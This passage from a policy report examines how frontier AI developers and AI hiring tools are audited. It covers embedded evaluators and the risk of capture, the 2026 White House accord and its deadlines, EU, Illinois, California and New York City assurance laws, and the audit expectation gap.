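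Rivals will not show each other everything either. The 2025 exercise covered models that were already public, and neither company opened its internal records to the other. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. Reciprocal testing is a useful source of new tests, but it can't show whether a company follows its own safety policies.

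### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Other companies would have to be able to check that each one really was slowing down, so he proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. As Krywko reports, the proposal for Anthropic has these main terms:

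- **Access.** The evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.
- **Publication.** They would have the right to publish their findings.
- **Redactions.** Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. It could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

Giving outside evaluators access like that of a company's own risk team would be a large improvement on testing a finished model from outside, which can't reveal a secret training run. But if managers kept a project from the risk team, the evaluators might never hear of it either.

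The evaluators would also need the right skills. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because otherwise nobody can audit the missing roles. Doing that for a whole company would make each team very large. Matching only the roles that matter for a particular claim seems more practical. To check a slowdown, evaluators would need someone who understands large training runs, but they could probably manage without a specialist in user interfaces.

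The redaction terms are the weakest part of the proposal. Publishing an unrepaired security flaw could be dangerous, so Chiodo goes too far in arguing that a company which reserves the right to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Allowing companies to redact "proprietary" information is a bigger problem, because almost anything useful inside a frontier developer could count as a trade secret.

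In its assessment of Anthropic that autumn, METR published its conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. A company can therefore follow a rule against suppressing unfavorable findings and still remove the evidence readers need to judge those findings.

Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". If so, the company shouldn't make the final decision on them. The evaluators and the company could agree in advance on an arbitrator who would read disputed passages in confidence and decide quickly. The company would lose some control over its secrets, but readers would know that the arbitrator had approved each disputed redaction.

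### Access and capture

The main objection to embedding is that it leads to capture, meaning that evaluators gradually adopt the company's interests as their own. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, have Friday drinks with the staff, and then find it hard to criticize people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In the study of supplier audits, familiarity was associated with leniency, which supports this concern.

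Supporters of this arrangement reply that no other gives outsiders enough access. Test results and documents can't reveal a project nobody mentions or a safety team whose warnings managers ignore. Chiodo himself says auditors primarily need access to people, and the easiest way to get that is to work near them. His two criticisms are compatible, since auditors can interview staff without a permanent desk at the company. But visitors see mostly what the company has prepared for them, and may not know whom to ask for.

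The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose 20 of 100 new models have a serious hidden problem, and visiting auditors find 10% of these problems and report all of them. Suppose also that embedded evaluators find 60%, but captured ones report only half of what they find.

| Auditors | Problems reported | Favorable reports | Favorable reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
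| Visiting | 2 | 98 | 18 (18%) |
| Embedded and captured | 6 | 94 | 14 (15%) |
| Embedded and not captured | 12 | 88 | 8 (9%) |

On these figures, even captured evaluators would report three times as many problems as visitors. The public would be better off with visitors only if the captured evaluators suppressed more than five-sixths of what they found. This is a strong argument for embedding evaluators as a way of finding problems.

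A favorable report from embedded evaluators should count for much less when nobody has taken steps to prevent the developer from capturing them. Capture removes most of the reliability gained from their access, and readers who know how much access the evaluators had may trust the report far more than they should. The limits of a visiting auditor's report are at least obvious.

Several steps could help embedded evaluators stay independent of the company. The American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long each may stay at one plant. Embedded evaluators could rotate in the same way, perhaps one every few months so that the team does not lose all its knowledge at once. Colleagues who have never worked at the company could review each report. A cooling-off period before evaluators take a job at the company would also help.

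A separate Anthropic proposal for regulation, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. An official system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one. Requiring developers to hire someone with no financial ties to them seems contradictory, unless the fee doesn't count as a tie or someone else pays it. But assigning evaluators would address a weakness in voluntary embedding, where a company can invite the evaluators it likes best and decide whether to invite them back.

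### The White House accord

The most prominent plan for a hybrid scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. A later White House statement lists Musk's company as SpaceX.

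The accord takes up a single page, plus a page of signatures. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
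2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This design is close to the three lines model with an outside auditor added. Its best feature is that the internal team and the outside auditor send their reports to the same independent committee. If the internal team reports that a filter works and the outside auditor disagrees, directors will see both reports, and managers can't quietly choose the more convenient one.

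The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalizing self-regulation in response to a series of AI safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The text allows for later laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

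The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on several with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The first two columns of the table below show the five commitments listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
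| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team is separate from the people it checks |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
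| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

The first commitment is looser than the accord. The accord calls for a team that checks whether the controls work, which is roughly what internal auditors do. A team that "monitors model safety" could be an ordinary safety team, which most of these companies already have. A company could meet the December deadline by renaming that team, without anyone inside checking the controls independently.

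The deadlines also bring in the auditor a month before the companies must have minimum standards. The auditor can then warn a company that a proposed standard is too vague to test, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging their own work. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so they will have a large part in writing the criteria for their own audits.

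### What the accord leaves undefined

The accord does not define who may carry out the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai, who heads an audit firm, made this criticism in Fortune in November. She points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. One might choose an evaluator that had helped design the controls and limit the work to a few easy questions, while another might give a team with no other ties to the company months of access to its systems.

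Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, argues that rules protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. A firm that plans three months of testing can't match the price of one that plans three days, and a company that only needs to "hire an external auditor" by December 31 has no formal reason to pay the difference.

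Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the auditors' quality. She also warns that costly requirements could exclude smaller developers. As a sign of progress, she cites a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The offering combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests. That pairing would suit the accord's third layer, since few firms are good at both kinds of work.

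None of the five December commitments sets a level of assurance, specifies what the auditor may see, or requires anyone to publish the report. A company could meet all five and give the public nothing beyond the auditor's name. Directors might still learn a great deal, but an employer that rents a tool built on one of these companies' models would have no new evidence about the tool.

The accord also doesn't settle how far the outside auditor may rely on the internal team. Under the test in ISA 610, an outside auditor could rely very little on a team formed in December during its first year, because the team would have no record of systematic work to judge. The first outside auditors should therefore test the most important controls themselves, even where the internal team has already approved them. In later years, they could rely on the team more if they repeat samples of its work and find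 it careful, and if their own new tests keep finding little that it missed.

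## What the law requires of each kind of auditor

The White House accord created no legal duties, but several governments have passed laws on assurance for AI services. These laws are easiest to compare by who must give assurance, what it must cover, and what level it must reach. Most specify the provider and coverage in detail but let the auditor choose the level.

| Law | Who gives the assurance | About what | Required level | Start |
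|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most stand-alone high-risk systems | The provider | The system meets the Act's requirements | None specified | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, some biometric systems and regulated products | Often an outside body | The same | None specified | December 2, 2027 (biometrics); August 2, 2028 (products) |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | The developer and outside evaluators | Systemic risks of the model | None specified | Voluntary, published July 2025 |
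| EU Digital Services Act | An independent auditor | A large platform's compliance | Reasonable assurance | In force |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party | A frontier developer's compliance | None specified | January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Its safety framework and risk assessments | None specified | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to | Rules for the auditors themselves | None specified | Criteria by January 1, 2028; registry by January 1, 2029 |
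| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody has to | A feasibility study | None specified | Study due November 1, 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | A hiring tool's selection rates | None specified | July 5, 2023 |

### The EU AI Act: mostly self-assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements for data, documentation, accuracy, human oversight and other such matters. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside auditor.

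An annex to the Act lists eight areas in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the procedure for each. In seven, including employment, education, credit and law enforcement, the provider must use "internal control", which involves no outside body. The hiring tool falls under employment, so its vendor would do the assessment.

Internal control has three steps, according to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the rules. The vendor first verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then checks the tool's technical documentation against the legal requirements. Finally, it verifies that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. If all three checks succeed, the vendor signs a declaration and adds the CE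 mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods.

Despite the similar name, internal control is not an internal audit. It doesn't require a separate audit function that reports to the board, so the engineers who built the tool could carry it out. An employer that sees the CE mark on a hiring tool can't infer that anyone outside the vendor has examined the tool.

According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, partly because professional certifiers had experience mainly in product safety. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available.

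### When the EU requires an outside body

The outside assessor, called a notified body, is an organization that a national authority has approved for this work. It can be involved in two kinds of case.

The first is biometric systems, such as those that identify people from their faces. The provider can choose internal control only if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards or a substitute issued by the Commission. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Those standards are late, so providers may have to use one when the rules start to apply. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts as the notified body.

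The second is AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying official standards, but for a product with AI it can do so only if it also applies standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

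The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what a notified body examines under the Act's own procedure: the quality management system, the technical documentation, and later whether the provider keeps to the approved system. The notified body can see the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. Although this is the EU's most demanding AI assessment, the notified body can examine the trained model itself (white-box access) only after exhausting every other reasonable means. The provider of a biometric system can usually choose its notified body, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat's original pollution audits.

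A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which doesn't include changes it planned and documented in the original assessment. The vendor could therefore retrain its tool every month within limits it had described in advance. It would probably need a new assessment if it replaced the frontier developer's model with a different one and hadn't planned to.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, days before the original deadline for stand-alone systems. The rules will now apply to those systems from December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

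According to the regulation's preamble, the delay is due to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment. The delay also applies to self-assessment, so a vendor without a CE mark in 2026 is not breaking this part of the law. The Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission had not yet added the changes to its online text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments, so it is a better starting point for a provider planning its assessment.

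### Frontier models and large platforms in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, which it calls systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models, but the Act itself doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests.

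The code lets a developer skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but a developer that does not want outside testing could write a call that few evaluators would answer.

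The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess the risks of the algorithms that recommend content. The European Commission's detailed rules, adopted in October 2023, require reasonable assurance. They also require auditors to consider inherent, control and detection risk, as financial auditors do.

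An audit firm must also be independent of the platform. It cannot sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations or justify not following them.

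The required reasonable assurance is harder to reach for some duties than for others. An auditor can easily check whether a platform published a required report, but will find it far harder to be as confident that the platform's measures against election manipulation, for example, were "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. The Act covers AI only when a designated platform or search engine uses it, so it does not cover the hiring tool's vendor.

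### Illinois: a compulsory annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

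The requirement covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue. A company that first qualifies after the start date has 90 days before the duty begins. The vendor in the running example is far too small to be covered, but the developer of the model behind its tool could be.

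The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must also publish a report on each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

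The developer writes its own framework, so it could pass the audit by following weak rules. But Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the auditor a reason to look beyond paperwork. If a developer announces that its model cannot help build a biological weapon, the auditor has to find out whether the company had reasonable grounds for saying so.

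The Act does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must also describe the auditor's method and the kind of information reviewed, and readers will have to judge the depth of the work from that description.

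Other terms affect how much weight a report can bear:

- **Independence.** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act has no rotation rule or cooling-off period.
- **Competence.** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.
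- **Access.** The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews or tests of the model, so the parties may disagree about whether these are included.
- **Content.** The report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, explain material departures from the rules, list the audit staff and disclose their conflicts of interest.
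- **Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

The state attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted version. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the permitted grounds, including trade secrets. This is a missed opportunity, because officials who read the full report in confidence could judge whether the redactions hid anything important.

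The emergency management agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required statement of its ownership and contacts, or for failing to correct false information in it. Only the attorney general can seek the larger penalties, which apply to developers that skip their audit or break their own framework, among other violations. These penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company the audit requirement covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The published report may therefore matter more than the fine, since customers and reporters can read it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later.

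### California and Virginia: rules for auditors without compulsory audits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on September 29, 2025, relies on disclosure and was a model for much of the Illinois law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by saying so. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have required annual outside audits from 2030.

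In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's approach as a first step. They argue that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and gives public bodies a role in checking those disclosures. This should produce better evidence for later laws.

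That argument depends on the checking. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. As the report discloses, one of its authors has since joined Anthropic, which SB 53 regulates, and another has joined the California emergency services office, which receives incident reports under the law.

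In September 2026, California passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a category of "independent verification organizations". By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for qualifying, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the assessed company. An organization may accept payment from the company it assesses at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending organizations that mislead it or do poor work.

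SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire one of these organizations. The California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary and gives January 1 as its effective date. An earlier draft, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), offered companies a stronger incentive. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. This largely avoids the problem with safe harbors for audited companies.

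The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from that date. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An ordinary investigation by a journalist would therefore probably not require registration.

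Registered auditors must avoid financial or personal ties that would impair their independence, and they may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier draft of the law also imposed a 12-month cooling-off period, but legislators dropped it. Members of the public can report misconduct by registered auditors. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules if they meet certain conditions, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

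Virginia's HB 797, as printed in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a commission to study whether a framework for verification organizations is feasible. The commission must consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, overstates the act by saying it directs the commission to recommend legislation to license auditors. The governor approved the act on April 8, 2026, and the commission's report was due on November 1.

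### What happened in New York City

Few of these requirements have been in force long enough to show whether compulsory audits work. The main exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers the kind of tool in the running example. Since July 5, 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

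Early in 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell University published *Null Compliance*, a study of how employers had responded. The researchers had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (fewer than 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer in the running example has a recruiter make the final choice, so it could decide that the score is only one consideration among several and that the tool needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring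 the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. The tools may be that even-handed, but the published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general. A published ratio of 0.6 would help a rejected applicant sue, so an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law does not apply.

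Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025, the New York State comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but had received only two about these tools in two years. 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's help line never reached the right department.

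Complaints were rare, which is unsurprising because applicants who never receive a notice may not know that software scored them. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Fines for a full year could in theory exceed $500,000, but they would deter few violations if the city rarely checks for them.

*Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 people who worked on these audits or studied them, reports that the law did not clearly define the covered tools or an independent auditor. Employers, vendors and auditors had to settle the definitions among themselves. The employer is also legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data, so an employer that rents a tool in New York should make sure the contract gives it a right to that data before signing.

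New York City's experience is strong evidence that a mandate achieves little when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them and nobody checks. It is much weaker evidence against compulsory audits in general. Illinois avoids part of the problem by using computing power and revenue to define who is covered. Only a handful of companies exceed those thresholds, so the state can also easily notice a missing report.

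### The dispute over compulsory audits

The American debate over mandatory audits began well before the Illinois law. In April 2023, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public how to make AI companies accountable, and received more than 1,400 comments. Some commenters wanted compulsory independent audits, while others, including industry groups, considered them premature without agreed standards. The NTIA's 2024 report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed, and called for work on guidelines for auditors. Congress has not passed a general requirement. MLex (2026) reported in September that federal legislation was still stalled, although California's governor and major AI companies were calling for national rules.

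Industry groups made a similar case in Illinois. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told legislators in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, as the Daily Herald reported. The objection is that auditors have no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, that too few of them are competent, and that a premature mandate could make poor methods permanent.

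People with no stake in avoiding audits share some of these concerns. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes assessing AI systems as an open technical problem and notes that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor, replied that a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms already existed alongside the large international accounting firms, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5. His reply addresses the concern about the number of firms better than the concern about their skill, since auditing a company's records and testing a frontier model take different expertise. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications and what the audit covers, which gives the companies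 being audited more time and a clearer idea of whom to hire.

TechNet's objection is strongest against a law that would require auditors to certify models as safe, but Illinois requires something narrower. Whether a developer tested a model before release, as it promised in its framework, is mostly a question of fact, and auditors in other industries routinely answer similar questions. Auditors have to use judgment when the developer promises something like "adequate" safeguards. They can report that such a promise is too vague to check, and publishing that finding would pressure the developer to write a clearer one.

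Waiting for standards also has drawbacks. Audit firms have little reason to train specialists until someone has to hire them, and standards bodies learn from audits that have taken place. Under a voluntary system, the developers with the most to hide can decline to be audited. These seem good reasons to require narrow compliance audits now and postpone requiring safety certification. But the law should make auditors state their level of assurance, so that nobody mistakes a first, limited review for the kind of opinion the Digital Services Act requires.

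The Illinois terms may still change. *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation* (Miller, 2026) reports that technology lobbyists plan to seek amendments before the law takes effect. A future federal law might also replace part of the Illinois law. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Congress could override that condition by barring states from regulating frontier developers.

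## What stakeholders expect an audit to guarantee

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo audits and publish the reports. Many readers will take a favorable report to mean that a developer's models are safe, but the auditor will have concluded only that the company substantially complied with the law and with a safety framework it wrote itself. This misreading is an example of the expectation gap.

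The term "expectation gap" comes from financial auditing. *Audit expectation gap* (Deepal and Jayamaha, 2022) traces it to a 1974 article by Liggio, who compared the performance accountants expect of themselves with what users of financial statements expect of them. Users usually expect more. *The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of research in dozens of countries, cites a 1994 survey of American investors in which 47% wanted absolute assurance that financial statements contained no material errors, and 71% wanted it for fraud. Accountants offer two levels of assurance, and even the higher one, reasonable assurance, is not absolute.

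### Porter's three parts

In 1993, Brenda Porter argued that earlier definitions were too narrow because they ignored the possibility that auditors were doing their job badly. She asked auditors, other people in finance and members of the public in New Zealand about 30 duties that an auditor might have, and divided the gap into three parts:

1. **Unreasonable expectations.** People expect something that auditors cannot reasonably do.
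2. **Weak standards.** Auditors could reasonably do it, but no law or professional rule requires them to.
3. **Poor performance.** The rules require it, but people believe that auditors do it badly.

In New Zealand, Porter attributed 50% of the gap to weak standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to poor performance. A 2017 study in Libya found almost the same split, but a later study by Porter and a colleague in the United Kingdom found that unreasonable expectations were the largest part. Porter's New Zealand figures suggest that many of the public's unmet expectations there were reasonable, although Quick notes that the auditing profession has tended to blame the gap on public misunderstanding.

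Each part needs a different remedy. Auditors can explain why an expectation is unreasonable, standard setters can strengthen weak rules, and training, supervision or discipline can improve poor work. Explaining audits to the public, for example, would not stop an auditor from skipping a required test.

When an audit provides less than stakeholders expect, it can be hard to tell whether the expectation is unreasonable or the auditing standards are weak. For example, finding fraud was once the main purpose of a financial audit. Auditors' duties later shifted away from it, and the profession could then say that people who expected auditors to find fraud had misunderstood their role. After repeated scandals, regulators gradually gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud.

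### Sorting the hiring tool's problems

Ema and colleagues apply the idea of an expectation gap to hiring. In their example, the public might expect an audit to confirm that an AI tool always accepts and rejects the right people, or that it has eliminated bias. An auditor can confirm only that agreed indicators are within agreed thresholds, and that the tool meets fairness criteria that the auditor and the company's management have defined. If the auditor can't examine the tool itself, the audit may show only that the provider's internal controls work.

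An auditor cannot confirm that every decision a hiring tool makes is correct, because the employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose the tool scores 1,000 applicants and the employer hires 50, of whom 40 do well. The success rate among hires is 80%, and it would still be 80% if the tool had rejected 100 people who would have been excellent.

"Unbiased" is also hard to guarantee because fairness can be measured in different ways. Ema and colleagues distinguish individual fairness, which means treating individuals alike regardless of group, from group fairness, which compares groups such as men and women. They warn that the two measures are not designed to be met together. The four-fifths rule is a group measure, so a tool can satisfy it and still treat two equally qualified applicants differently.

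Two questions help to sort these mismatches into Porter's three parts. The first is whether a competent auditor could have established the point at a reasonable cost. If not, the expectation is unreasonable. If so, the second question is whether the audit's criteria required the auditor to establish it. If they did not, the standards are weak, and if they did, the auditor performed poorly.

| What the employer or applicants expect | What happened in the audit | Part of the gap | Remedy |
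|---|---|---|---|
| Every rejected applicant was unsuitable | Nobody had evidence of how rejected applicants would have performed | Unreasonable expectation | Explain this limit in the report |
| The tool has no bias of any kind | The auditor compared men and women but not age groups, because the criteria did not mention age | Unreasonable expectation for "any kind", weak standards for age | Explain the limit and add age to the criteria |
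| The result still applies after the vendor changes models | The criteria did not mention changes | Weak standards | Require a new test after a material change |
| The test applications resembled real ones | The criteria required this, but the auditor accepted the vendor's file unchecked | Poor performance | Train and supervise auditors |
| The auditor would report a failing ratio | The auditor changed 0.70 to 0.80 to keep the client | Poor performance | Have someone else choose the auditor and repeat some tests |

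Weak standards probably explain much of the gap in AI auditing. In 2023, Ema and colleagues found no standardized criteria or procedures for AI audits, so auditors had to design their own. Davis and colleagues reviewed system audits and identified more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities, and over 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. An employer who hears that a tool has "passed an AI audit" therefore can't tell which qualities the auditor examined. These counts suggest that telling the public to expect less would not be enough to close the gap, although they don't measure the gap itself, and Porter's percentages for financial audits may not apply to AI.

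Applicants may also reject the audit's criteria. If the vendor and its auditor chose the definition of fairness, an applicant who prefers another definition hasn't misunderstood the audit. Explaining the audit won't resolve that disagreement, but the vendor could consult applicants or their representatives beforehand.

### What each reader needs

Expectations also differ because readers use audits to make different decisions. Brundage and colleagues argue that no single kind of audit can serve all of them equally well. An audit deep enough for the most demanding readers would be an unnecessary burden in other cases, while a lighter one would not meet those readers' needs. The table applies this idea to the hiring tool and the companies behind it.

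| Reader | Decision | Most costly error | Assurance needed | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Whether to release a product or order repairs | Believing that managers have fixed a serious fault when they haven't | Frequent, unredacted findings, including early doubts | Internal auditors, with outside checks on the largest risks |
| Business customer | Whether to rent the tool, and for which jobs | Relying on a tool that breaks the law or the contract | A conclusion about the version and jobs in question | A third-party auditor, or the customer's own |
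| Insurer | Whether to insure the vendor, and at what price | Missing a fault that many policyholders share | Comparable results for many companies and the models they use | Third-party auditors who use the same methods |
| Investor | Whether to invest, and at what price | Missing a liability that could ruin the company | A conclusion about company-wide controls and public claims | A third-party auditor with no stake in the company |
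| Regulator | Whether to intervene | Missing a serious violation | Evidence about each legal duty, with access to the full report | An accredited third-party auditor and the regulator's own inspectors |
| Job applicant | Whether to apply, ask for a human review or complain | Failing to notice an unfair rejection | Published results for relevant groups and a way to challenge decisions | A third-party auditor the vendor did not choose, backed by a regulator |

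A board can act on weaker evidence than an audit's other readers can. If an internal auditor suspects that the tool misreads some résumés, checking might delay a release by two weeks, while ignoring a real fault could lead to a lawsuit. Directors should therefore want to hear about suspicions that an auditor could not yet publish. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving boards and executives the full report and outsiders a summary or redacted version.

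The employer needs an outside view partly because it can't see changes inside the vendor. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, points out that outsiders have little way to see when a company scales back its internal governance. A shared third-party audit also saves each customer from doing its own evaluation. If someone later accuses the employer of negligence, the audit may help show that it took reasonable care.

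How good the audit has to be depends on what the employer could lose. Suppose that renting a tool that breaks the four-fifths rule would cost it $400,000, and that turning down a sound tool would cost it $40,000 in recruiters' time. Renting costs less on average only if the chance that the tool breaks the rule is below about 9% (40 ÷ 440). In the earlier example of 100 tools, about 8% of favorable reports were wrong when the vendors' controls caught half of the broken tools, and 20% were wrong when they caught none. A favorable report would therefore justify renting only in the first case.

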